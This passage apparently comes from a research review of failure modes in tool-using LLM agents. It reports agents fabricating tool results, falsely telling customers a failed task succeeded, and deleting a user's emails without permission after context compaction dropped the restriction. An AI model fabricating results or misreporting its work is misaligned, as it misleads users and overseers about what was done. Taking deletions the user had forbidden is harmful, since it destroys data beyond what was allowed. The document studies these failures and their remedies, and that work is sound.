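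An agent can also report a tool's result without calling the tool. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested 13 agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Depending on the model, between 0 and 42.5 per cent of traces contained such a report. The models were mostly from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Much of this came from the scaffolding, the software that connects the model to its tools. When a model wrote a tool call and then a final answer in the same piece of text, without waiting for the result, the software accepted the answer and never ran the call. The instructions also listed the tools without their argument names, and agents then guessed "duration" where the tool expected "duration_minutes". Better software would prevent many of these errors without any change to the model.

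Invented results are easy to miss. Three people labelled a sample of the traces as correct or incorrect, and by majority vote they accepted eight in which the agent had run no tool but described a plausible result. They had a description of each task to check against, but not the true answer.

### When the tool returns nothing useful

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, forced a model to call a tool that never returned the value it needed. They asked for values such as a bank balance or a patient's latest blood result, all from fictional systems, and the tool gave the same unusable reply every time the model retried. In the main experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 688 such questions. In 14.1 per cent of its responses, it either stated a value or gave a false reason for withholding one. Nearly all of these responses stated a value.

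Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four agents on 30 longer tasks with real files and databases, and introduced faults such as a locked database or a file the agent had no permission to read. Most tasks could still be finished another way. The agents gave a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 5.5 per cent of runs with DeepSeek-V4, 18.7 per cent with Llama-3.1-70B, 19.0 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 25.9 per cent with Llama-3.1-8B.

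In both studies the rate depended heavily on what the tool returned.

| What the tool returned | Sethi and colleagues | Kaynar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit error message | 0% | 6 to 15%, depending on the error |
| A valid but empty result | 8.1% | 19.8% |
| Garbled data | 23.3% | 16.4% |
| The word "REDACTED" in place of the value | 45.3% | not tested |
| Incomplete data | 3.5% | 38.3% |

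The two figures for incomplete data differ so much because the replies were incomplete in different ways. Sethi and colleagues cut the reply off before the value, so the model could see that the value was missing. Kaynar and colleagues returned only some of the rows, which looked like a complete table. One agent added up half the rows and reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars when the correct total was 48,750. In 91 per cent of the runs where a fault returned incomplete or garbled data, the agent repeated the affected call at most once.

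Not all of these answers are inventions in the ordinary sense. The revenue figure was the correct sum of the rows the agent had received. Sethi and colleagues also count answers that repeat the tool's reply unchanged, such as "#Zx!!" for an account balance, so the 45.3 per cent may include many of these. Their zero rate of false answers after explicit errors comes from one model on single lookups. Kaynar and colleagues' agents still gave false answers after plain refusals, including 15.3 per cent of the time when the operating system denied them permission.

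An empty result is particularly hard to interpret because it can mean either that there was nothing to find or that the search was wrong. In Dar's security task, 4 to 14 per cent of verdicts came directly after a failed lookup.

### Reports of work not done

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that tell a customer the job is finished when it is not. The study used 9,876 published runs from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program checks the final state of the database. The runs came from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of these runs, 1,730 failed, and in 616 of the failures (36 per cent, or about 6 per cent of all runs) the agent claimed success in its closing message.

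The share of failures that ended in a false claim ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The share also varied by task. It was 45 per cent for airlines and 47 per cent for shops, but only 3 per cent for telephone support, where the simulated customer could check the state of the device. The customer's ability to check may explain the difference, though the telephone tasks differed in other ways too.

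Advani identified false claims by searching the closing messages for phrases such as "successfully" and "has been processed". In a check of 200 messages, people agreed with the labels 91.5 per cent of the time. But the labels combine the message's wording with the result of the whole task, so an agent that issued a refund and then failed at something else could count as making a false claim. Labels based on wording can also be badly wrong. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, found that poker-playing agents seemed to act against their stated decision 22 to 26 per cent of the time when software inferred the decision from free text, but less than 2 per cent of the time when the agents marked it explicitly.

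In a second set of tasks, agents recorded success or failure in a database field, which avoids the problem of wording. They recorded success in 76 per cent of 1,879 failed runs. Advani left out runs that stopped without recording anything, and the agents ran on much older models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.

None of these figures are for the strongest models of autumn 2026. The newest models in Advani's study date from around the end of 2025, and Kaynar and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 only to grade the answers.

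### How people remember things that did not happen

The best-known laboratory method for producing false memories uses lists of words. In experiments that Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott published in 1995, people heard lists such as "bed, rest, awake, tired, dream", in which every word was related to a missing word, in this case "sleep". When people tried to recall the list, they often included "sleep", and many later said they remembered hearing it.

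Source monitoring, a theory developed largely by the psychologist Marcia Johnson and her colleagues, offers an explanation for false memories. People judge where a memory came from by its qualities, such as how much visual or auditory detail it contains, and by what seems plausible, because memories are not labeled with their origin. Someone who hears "bed," "rest" and "dream" may think of sleep and later mistake the thought for a word they heard.

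Confabulation is more severe than ordinary false memory. Neurologists use the word for false accounts that some patients with brain damage or memory disorders give without meaning to deceive. A patient who has been in hospital for weeks might describe spending yesterday at the office. These accounts often contain real memories from the wrong time.

Some model errors closely resemble the word-list error. When asked for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, GPT-4o named the right university but gave the title as "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". The real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning". If the real title was in the training text, the model may have retained an inexact version of it, and false memory is a fair comparison. If it was not, the model had nothing to misremember and produced the kind of title such a person might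 have written.

The comparison with false memory is weaker for an agent's errors about its own run. When the agent misreports a tool's reply, that reply is usually still in the context window, word for word, so the error is more like misreading a document than misremembering it.

### False memory, confabulation or bluffing?

Some people, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, prefer to say that models confabulate. A person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there, but a chatbot answering a question perceives nothing. Kalai and colleagues keep the word "hallucination" but accept that the human experience is fundamentally different. "Confabulation" describes the behaviour better, because it means filling a gap with something plausible, without intending to deceive. It fits the cause less well, because a patient confabulates after something has gone wrong in the brain,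 whereas a model that guesses may be doing what its training rewarded. Kalai and colleagues compare such a model to a student bluffing in an exam.

In the tool studies, agents had the original record and still gave false answers. If agents' errors were like false memories, giving them the record should have corrected most of the errors, so these results count against that comparison.

A bluffing student knows that they don't know the answer, and would stop bluffing if there were no penalty for admitting it. Sethi and colleagues tried something similar with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They told it to begin each answer with a line stating whether the lookup had succeeded or failed, and listed the kinds of reply that counted as failure. False answers fell from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent. The model could evidently recognise most of the bad replies once it had instructions to do so and an accepted way to report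 them.

A confabulating patient does not notice the gap in memory, so asking for honesty should do little. Kaynar and colleagues saw this in agents given incomplete data. When they told agents to report missing data and never make up a value, false answers after a denied permission fell from 15 to 6 per cent, but false answers after incomplete data went from 38 to 40 per cent. Removing written reasoning, however, raised false answers after incomplete data from 38 to 52 per cent. Bluffing therefore seems the better comparison when the agent can see that something is missing, and confabulation when it can't. In the second case the agent needs some sign that its data are incomplete, such as a count of the rows it should have received.

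## What goes wrong when an agent's context fills up?

An agent can lack information because a tool returned only half a table, or lose information it once had because its run has grown long. Developers measure the length of a run and the size of the context window in tokens, chunks of text that average a little less than one English word.

### Three kinds of loss

Suppose the agent booking the trip to Lisbon has read several hundred hotel pages since the user asked for free cancellation. Even if that request is still in the context window, the model may use it less well than it would in a short conversation, and book a room the user can't cancel.

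Once the context window is nearly full, the scaffolding has to remove something. One method is truncation, which deletes the oldest messages and leaves the rest unchanged. The request was the first message, so truncation deletes it first unless the scaffolding protects it.

The other common method is compaction, in which a model summarises the run so far and the scaffolding replaces the original text with the summary. If the summary reads "Flight booked for 14 May, now find a hotel near the conference centre", the agent still has its goal but has lost the condition about cancellation. A summary can also distort a condition, for example by turning a limit of £600 for the whole trip into £600 for the hotel.

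A larger window postpones truncation and compaction, but it also lets more text build up for the model to use badly.

### Accuracy falls with length alone

Models can do worse on long inputs even when they can find the relevant part. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, with the necessary facts at the start, the question at the end and irrelevant essays in between. When asked separately to copy out the facts and the question word for word from 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B did so exactly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, as many as without the essays. Its accuracy in answering the problems still fell by 24 per cent at that length.

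Blank space had a similar effect. In one example, the problem stated that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. A model correctly gave x3 as 146. When the researchers inserted 25,000 spaces before the question, the model restated the facts, worked out that x2 was 100, and then concluded that it couldn't find x3 because it lacked the value of x2. Accuracy also fell when the facts came immediately before the question, and when the researchers masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it.

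The effect varied between models. When the filler was blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 to 8.5 points on school arithmetic problems, while Gemini gained 6 to 9. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks.

Newer models still get worse as their input grows. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to a million tokens, and most got gradually worse up to 128,000. Beyond that, some fell abruptly. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, lost 12 points between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were not among the models that fell abruptly. Accuracy also depends on where information appears in the input. In *General Decision Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 were least accurate when the fact they needed was near the middle.

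Longer inputs can also lead to more hallucination. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median accuracy loss of 10.4 percentage points. Much of the loss came from invented answers about things not in the documents. For GLM 4.5 Air, the rate of such answers rose from 3.4 to 12.4 per cent. One model did not get worse, so the decline is not inevitable over that range.

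Most of these tests involve answering questions. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a 2025 study of web agents, which succeeded at 40 to 50 per cent of short tasks. When the same tasks were placed in a longer history, the agents succeeded at fewer than 10 per cent, even though the information they needed was still in the context window.

### Keeping count for 400 steps

A score for the whole task can't show which part breaks down first. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored the parts of a ledger task separately. Each step of the task was easy. The model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with its reasoning mode switched off.

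Each message contained a four-character code, two whole numbers and a random string. The model had to reply with the number of records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the string. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead of giving the sum. Each reply went back into the context uncorrected, so earlier errors could make later ones more likely, an effect called self-conditioning. Serval ran 400 steps with each of 20 random seeds.

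The count was right at all 8,000 steps, both in the original experiment and when Serval repeated it on a second machine. Errors in the codes and sums stayed at about 4 or 5 per 1,000 steps. Errors about duplicates rose from about 2 per 1,000 steps in the first half of a run to 11 in the second half, counting each run only up to its first such error.

Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant prose and made-up codes before each record. The counter now failed in all 20 runs on both machines, and it rarely recovered. On one machine, 5,072 of the 8,000 lines had the wrong count. The longest prompt in these experiments was 24,401 tokens, well below the window's 40,960-token limit, so the software had not removed anything.

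Useful text did damage as well. The table gives the results from the second machine.

| Text added before each step | Runs with a counter error | Duplicate errors per 1,000 steps, up to the first in each run | Code and sum errors per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| The task's rules | 6 of 8 | 140 | 6.9 |
| A list of the codes seen so far | 20 of 20 | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| Irrelevant prose and codes | 20 of 20 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

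The list of codes helped the model recognise duplicates but made it lose count, typically by step 18. A block in the same format, with codes that never occurred in the ledger, made it lose count about as early in 19 of 20 runs. Serval had first suspected that the list's content was the cause, but this comparison was too imprecise to settle whether the content matters.

### A wrong count that nobody corrects

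The counter's stability without added text may be less impressive than it looks, because the model only has to add one to the number in its previous reply. Serval tested this with software that, at about step 100, added 10 to the count in the model's reply before putting the reply into the history. In all 20 runs the model continued from the false number and never corrected it.

In a second set of runs, every later message began with the last correct count. All 20 runs returned to the right number, usually after one step and always within two.

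The reminder also prevented failures when the context contained irrelevant text. Over 200 steps, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant block alone, in 19 when a neutral sentence as long as the reminder followed the block, and in none when the reminder followed it. The extra length therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though the reminder's wording may have helped as well as the number in it.

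A single reminder right after the first error was much less dependable. Of the 15 runs with an error, four then stayed correct to the end, four recovered but later relapsed, and five never recovered. One recovered only briefly, and one ended too soon to judge.

The main results come from one small model, run without reasoning on an artificial task in French. Larger models in the same family recognised duplicates better, but Serval did not test them with the added text. Reasoning might also change the results. The reminders came from software that always had the true count, and a working agent would need another reliable source for it.

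### What truncation removes

The losses from truncation are the easiest to predict. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a version that keeps only the five most recent turns of a conversation. It preserved at most 0.4 per cent of the restrictions users stated in their first message. The rate was higher, 17.5 per cent, for restrictions taken from real software projects, because some agents had repeated the restriction to themselves while working.

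Software can choose more carefully what to delete. According to *CTXAgent* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code first clears old tool outputs, and summarises the conversation only when the window is nearly full. An agent can usually reread a file whose contents were removed from its context, but it cannot recover a removed user instruction unless the software has saved a copy.

### How compaction works

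*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes compaction in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a run crosses a threshold set somewhat below the window's limit, the software sends the whole history to the model with a fixed instruction to summarise it. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the instruction, which calls for progress so far, key decisions, remaining steps, and any constraints or user preferences. The agent then continues from the summary. If the window fills again, the model has to summarise a history that already contains a summary. Codex shows users a warning that several compactions can make the model less accurate.

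*TraceLab* (2026) identified compactions in records of real coding sessions by sudden drops in the amount of text sent to the model. At least one compaction occurred in 4.5 per cent of Claude sessions and 18.4 per cent of Codex sessions. Sessions with any compaction had an average of 3.7 compactions.

Compaction can improve an agent's performance even though it loses information. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), a paper presenting a compaction tool, tested a model with 1.2 billion parameters on questions about earlier agent sessions. The model answered 34 per cent of them correctly with a summary, 25 per cent with a truncated history and 18 per cent with the full history. A larger model with a small context window solved 53 per cent of the long coding tasks with compaction and 41 per cent without it.

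### How a restriction disappears from a summary

Wang and colleagues gave an agent running on GPT-OSS-120B an inbox of 460 emails. The user asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, but added "don't act until I tell you to". The agent began listing emails and suggesting deletions, and when the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it into a summary. In one session, the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails and left out the instruction to wait. The user then sent a short message telling the agent to continue, and the agent deleted ten emails.

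The researchers made 20 such summaries and continued from each one five times, using a different message each time, such as "Keep going", for a total of 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the restriction. Summaries kept the restriction in only a quarter of the sessions, even though the instruction for writing the summary had a separate heading for constraints and preferences.

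Wang and colleagues designed the experiment after Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, reported a similar incident in February 2026. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), she said her agent, OpenClaw, had deleted emails because of compaction. TechCrunch could not independently verify the incident (*A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok*), and Yue said she had not worked out the whole cause (Windows Central, *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*). The controlled experiment is therefore much better evidence than her account that compaction can have this effect.

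A second experiment separates the loss caused by compaction from the loss caused by length. GPT-OSS-120B received a long history of agent work and then a request that tested one of six restrictions. For example, the request might be to email somebody after the user had told the model only to draft emails.

| What the model had in its context | How often it followed the restriction |
|---|---|
| The full history, with the restriction never stated | 27.8% |
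| The full history, with the restriction stated | 73.4% |
| A summary of the history that contained the restriction | 31.8% |
| A summary, with the restriction added at the end | 99.7% |

The model broke the restriction about a quarter of the time even when the restriction was still in its context window. After compaction, it complied little more often than if the user had never mentioned the restriction.

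On average, 17 per cent of restrictions survived across all the methods that Wang and colleagues tested, including truncation. The summaries stayed about the same length however long the history was, so a longer history left less room for each restriction. In one set of agent tasks, survival reached about 90 per cent with only 10,000 tokens of history. At 100,000 tokens in the same set, the best open model's summaries kept 36 per cent of restrictions from the first message and 80 per cent of those from the last. Calling a restriction important also made it more likely to survive, but it could still be lost.

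Given the same summarising instruction for both, GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest model the researchers used for summaries, kept 98 per cent of restrictions in research tasks but 6.7 per cent in long chats. The researchers had built each chat by joining many separate conversations, which probably made it unusually hard to summarise. They did not test the leading agents of 2026, which may do better, especially if they manage their own context. *CTXAgent* cites work in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did better by editing their context as a file than by relying on summaries like those in Codex.

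### How people forget

The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimates that working memory, which people use to hold a phone number in mind while dialling it, has room for only about four unrelated items. A context window can hold a whole book word for word, but some of the errors that result from the two limits look alike.

Interruptions make people lose their place. In experiments that Erik Altmann and colleagues published in 2014, people worked through a fixed sequence of steps and occasionally had to stop for a brief typing task. Interruptions of about three seconds doubled how often people resumed at the wrong step, and those of about four and a half seconds tripled it. They did not make more errors within the steps. Similarly, Serval's irrelevant text disrupted the count without clearly affecting the sums. The causes may differ, because the people had to remember their place, while the model's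 last count was still in its context.

People also forget intentions, like the nurse who gave a dose late because of a lapse. She may remember as soon as she sees the patient, because the intention is still in her memory and the patient is a cue. If an agent's summary leaves out the instruction "don't act until I tell you to", no cue can bring it back unless it exists somewhere else.

Another cause of forgetting is proactive interference, in which older memories get in the way of newer ones, as when a driver walks to yesterday's parking space. In the second half of Serval's runs, Qwen3-8B wrongly reported 39 of 3,740 new codes as duplicates, compared with one of 3,860 in the first half. Serval suggests that the accumulated codes could have interfered with one another, but the context was also longer by then, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

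Compaction is perhaps closer to a change of shift than to forgetting. The Codex instruction is to write a handover summary for another model. A nurse starting a shift knows that the notes are incomplete and can ask a colleague or look at the chart. *CliffCompaction* (2026) observes that, by contrast, a model given a mostly correct summary proceeds as if it were complete and does not go back to the original files. The agents in the previous section made a similar mistake when they added up half a table because it looked complete. *CliffCompaction* proposes keeping recent text word for word for as long as possible, although this means losing older material entirely.

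### Notes and checklists

People write things down so they don't forget them, and some of these aids also work for models. When Du and colleagues had GPT-4o copy out the relevant facts before answering, much as a pilot reads back an instruction, its accuracy rose by up to 4 per cent. Serval's reminder worked like a note of the current count kept beside the ledger.

A note has to be short, correct and in view when the model needs it. Repeating all the rules before each step, as someone might reread a checklist, led to errors about duplicates within 25 steps in every run. Serval tested this with only eight seeds on the main machine, however. A wrong note could be worse than none, since the model followed a falsified count in its own history every time.

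To preserve restrictions, Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and copy any lasting instruction to a separate list. The software added this list after every summary. The lists preserved 90 to 95 per cent of the restrictions, and in a multiple-choice test the agent's model followed them 93 to 96 per cent of the time. *RECAP* (2026) uses a simpler method: it keeps the user's original request word for word and summarises the rest. This protects conditions in the original request, but not those the user adds later.

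A written reminder works only if the model obeys it. In the inbox experiment, when the user repeated the restriction right after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions instead of 30. In one of these, it asked the user for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

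## Why do agents repeat and compound their errors?

Agents would fail more often on long tasks even if a long context did no harm, because each extra step is another chance to err. A simple formula gives the size of this effect when every step is equally risky. But the risk can rise after an error, partly because the error stays in the agent's context.

### How far a constant error rate goes

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and never corrects an error, so that one wrong step spoils the task. Its chance of getting H steps right in a row is p^H. To find the run length that it completes with probability s, set p^H equal to s and take logarithms:

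H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that is right 99 per cent of the time at each step (p = 0.99) has an even chance (s = 0.5) of completing about 69 steps, because ln(s)/ln(p) is about 69. At 99.9 per cent, the figure is about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point makes the run ten times as long, which is why Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that slow progress on short tests can hide fast progress on long tasks. The run is shorter if the agent must be more reliable. With p still at 0.99, an 80 per cent chance of success (s = 0.8) limits it to about 22 steps.

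The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar calculation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He used results from METR, which tests agents on tasks and measures each task's length by the time a person needs to complete it. If an agent's risk of failure is the same for every minute of human work, its success rate halves each time the task length increases by a fixed amount, just as the amount of a radioactive isotope halves over a fixed period.

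Ord later concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish whether it does. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1 per cent risk of failure per minute and the other half 10 per cent. Agents fail nearly all the long, riskier tasks, so almost all their successes on long tasks are on the safer ones. The curve of success rate against task length then flattens as if the risk fell during a task, although it is constant within each one.

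Repeated runs of the same task help because they show how much tasks differ in difficulty. Zhao's analysis of such runs in one release of METR's data is evidence against a steady or falling risk for all five frontier models. In a later release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Both analyses rest on assumptions that can't be verified from the data. Scoring every step of a run is a more direct method.

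### Keeping a running sum

Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. If the first word is "alarm" (88) and the second is "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and then 57.

They scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. A model that replied 89 and then 58 would get the first turn wrong and the second right. An error carried forward counts only once, so a falling score means the model is making new errors.

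The models were open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and they answered without reasoning first. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of completing 15 turns without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, its chance of having made no errors would have stayed above 50 per cent until turn 69.

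The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly over long conversations when they did only one of these tasks. They got worse when they also had to keep a running total.

### Putting errors into the history

The fall in accuracy could come from the length of the conversation or from the errors in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

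Even with a fully correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. This further drop is called self-conditioning, and the experiment is good evidence that the errors cause it, because the length and format of the history stayed the same.

Larger models lost less accuracy as the history grew longer, but they were still vulnerable to errors in it. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history was correct, but less accurate when it contained errors.

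Sinha and colleagues suggest that agents repeat their errors because language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text. After a long series of wrong totals, another wrong total is a plausible continuation. The same tendency lets a model pick up a task from a few correct examples in its instructions.

The running sum is an artificial task, so they also read records of failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33 per cent on WebShop (a simulated shop) and 48 per cent on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These estimates are rough, because people can often disagree about whether a step in such a task is correct.

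### Reasoning, shorter histories and self-checks

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect of earlier errors in the Qwen3 models. With their reasoning mode on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Developers trained this mode by rewarding correct results, which may have made the models favor the right answer over a likely continuation. The software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models did not refer back to their old answers.

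Ordinary Gemma 3 models still got worse as the share of errors rose, even when asked to think step by step. This test gives weaker evidence because the researchers had to write artificial reasoning for every earlier turn.

In another test, Gemma 3 12B saw only the most recent turns. The shorter the history, the longer the model kept going. But a running sum requires only the last total, while an agent booking a trip also needs the user's first message.

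Another attempted remedy was to prompt the models to check the previous total at every turn and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step became more accurate in the early turns, but the checking filled the context window sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking.

Reasoning also lets a model do far more steps within a single reply. Of two models from 2025, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with 80 per cent accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432. If the formula holds, GPT-5 was about 99.99 per cent accurate per step and Claude Sonnet 4 about 99.95 per cent, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points let GPT-5 add about five times as many numbers.

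### Wrong drafts of the same problem

Reasoning protects a model less when the earlier error is an attempt at the problem the model is now solving. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. The table shows accuracy on 13 fairly hard problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each.

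| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% |

One wrong draft did little harm to the strongest models. Across four sets of competition problems, its effect on GPT-5 ranged from a gain of about one point to a loss of about six. The open models usually lost much more.

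The drafts also affected the form of the new answers. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Models that had seen a wrong draft gave answers more similar to it in structure than the answers they gave without one. Telling the models that the draft was wrong and not to copy it did not restore their accuracy on most tests.

Agents that repeatedly revise their own work can compound their errors. GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate with each round of revision, whereas taking the most common answer from several independent attempts made it more accurate.

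### Errors that later steps inherit

An error can also spread without making the agent more error-prone. If the agent booking the trip to Lisbon enters the wrong arrival date for the flight and then copies it into the hotel search, the hotel booking will be wrong even though the agent copied the date correctly. Similarly, the model in Serval's ledger task kept correctly adding one to a count that the software had falsified.

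*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how such errors persist. A missing filter early in a data analysis inflates a count, later steps use the count as if it were right, and the final report is internally consistent but wrong. As the work grows, agents tend to make local fixes when they should recheck their assumptions.

Inherited errors are common in long data analyses. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), errors specific to long tasks made up from 52 per cent of failures (GPT-5.4) to 69 per cent (Kimi-K2.6). The largest group was turns that were correct in themselves but used a wrong result from an earlier turn. Failures to recall earlier information were less frequent.

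The remedy depends on the mechanism. Removing old errors from the context may help against self-conditioning. An inherited error is already in the agent's files or bookings, and somebody has to find and correct it there.

### Loops

Agents sometimes keep repeating the same action. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to count groups of online servers on a grid. The agent searched for an unvisited server three times without marking the one it found as visited, so it got the same coordinates each time.

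Loops can also involve several actions. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026) defines one pattern as alternating between two calls, as when an agent keeps moving between a list of hotels and the page of one hotel. *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a household task in which an agent had put a tomato in the microwave without cooling it first. The agent then examined the microwave, opened it, saw the tomato, closed it and examined it again.

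An agent may have good reason to repeat itself, such as retrying a call because a server was busy or rerunning a test after changing the code. Chen and colleagues therefore count a loop only when the agent makes an identical call and gets an identical result. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) counts any identical call, and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts only runs of three or more. Because these definitions differ, the rates in the table are not directly comparable.

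| Model and conditions | What counts as repetition | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, full history | Same call, same result | 29.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, history summarised | Same call, same result | 57.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, two sets of questions | Same call | 30 to 45% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, search returns one result | Same call | 66.9% |
| An unnamed model, "Model F" | Same call three or more times in a row | 12.4% |
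| An unnamed model, "Model E" | Same call three or more times in a row | 28.9% |

These figures are shares of runs with at least one repetition, so they are compatible with the rates in Dar's security task, where only 3 to 11 of every thousand steps needlessly repeated a call.

Runs with loops fail more often. When the software summarised the history, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48 per cent of its looping runs and 12 per cent of the others. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 85 and 68 per cent. But hard tasks could cause both the loops and the failures, so these figures don't measure how much harm the loops do.

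Chen and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained models to prefer the action that had eventually broken a loop over the one that had continued it. In Qwen3-8B, this cut the share of looping runs from 57.3 to 6.1 per cent, but success rose only from 25.1 to 25.9 per cent. In Qwen3-32B, looping fell from 38.5 to 12.9 per cent and success rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. The smaller model seems to have looped mostly because it was already stuck, while the larger one could apparently solve more of the tasks once it stopped wasting steps.

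### Why agents get stuck

An agent may repeat a call because it has no record of making it. To test this, Chen and colleagues cut off 300 summarised histories just before Qwen3-8B chose its next action. The model repeated its latest call in 3.3 per cent of samples when the history included that call and its result, and in 48.8 per cent when both were removed.

Summarising makes loops more common because the agent loses the record of what it has done, but this can't explain every loop. Qwen3-8B looped in 29 per cent of runs even with its full history. With summaries, it repeated a call that still appeared word for word in its context in a quarter of runs. Adding a list of past actions to the summary made little difference, and between 52 and 63 per cent of runs still looped.

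Models may also repeat an action because they tend to continue patterns, as they do with wrong totals. When software refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result, Qwen3-8B still tried to repeat a call in 71.3 per cent of tasks, about as often as before. Nobody has shown that self-conditioning is the cause. A model that fails to find a better option would also keep repeating the call.

Uninformative feedback may also be a cause, since an empty result does not indicate what the agent should change. Gemini 3 Flash often repeated a call after an empty result, but it also did so after a message that the call had failed, so clear feedback does not always prevent repetition. When the same model planned the whole task before acting, the share of runs with repeated calls fell to between 2 and 6 per cent.

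An agent may be more likely to repeat an action when its observation has not changed. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), moderate noise in the agent's observations correlated with fewer loops and more success. If the noise caused the improvement, it may have done so by making each situation look slightly different.

Yu and colleagues compared two ways of breaking loops in an agent that used Jev, a fast decision model that writes no reasoning. When Jev was about to repeat an action for the third time in the same situation, the software either made it take its next-best action or let a reasoning model choose up to two actions.

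| Tasks | Jev alone | Next-best action | Brief help from a reasoning model (average of seven) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 77.6% | 88.8% | 98.6% |
| Finding and fetching with a map | 39.0% | 62.0% | 99.1% |
| Cooking | 54.0% | 66.0% | 84.1% |

Blocking the repetition helped, but Jev often needed a better idea of what to do next. Some cooking actions can't be undone, so help can achieve less once a loop has begun.

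Some loops come from the program that calls the model, not from the model's choices. A developer may write a program that requests a plan from the model and retries whenever the reply is badly formatted, with no limit on the number of attempts. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned 6,549 agent projects and found 68 failures in which nothing reliably stopped the repetition. A retry limit would end such a loop, but it wouldn't correct the reply.

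### Practice and fatigue in people

Sinha and colleagues contrast the models, whose error rate rose, with people, who they say typically get better at a task with practice. They did not test people on the running-sum task.

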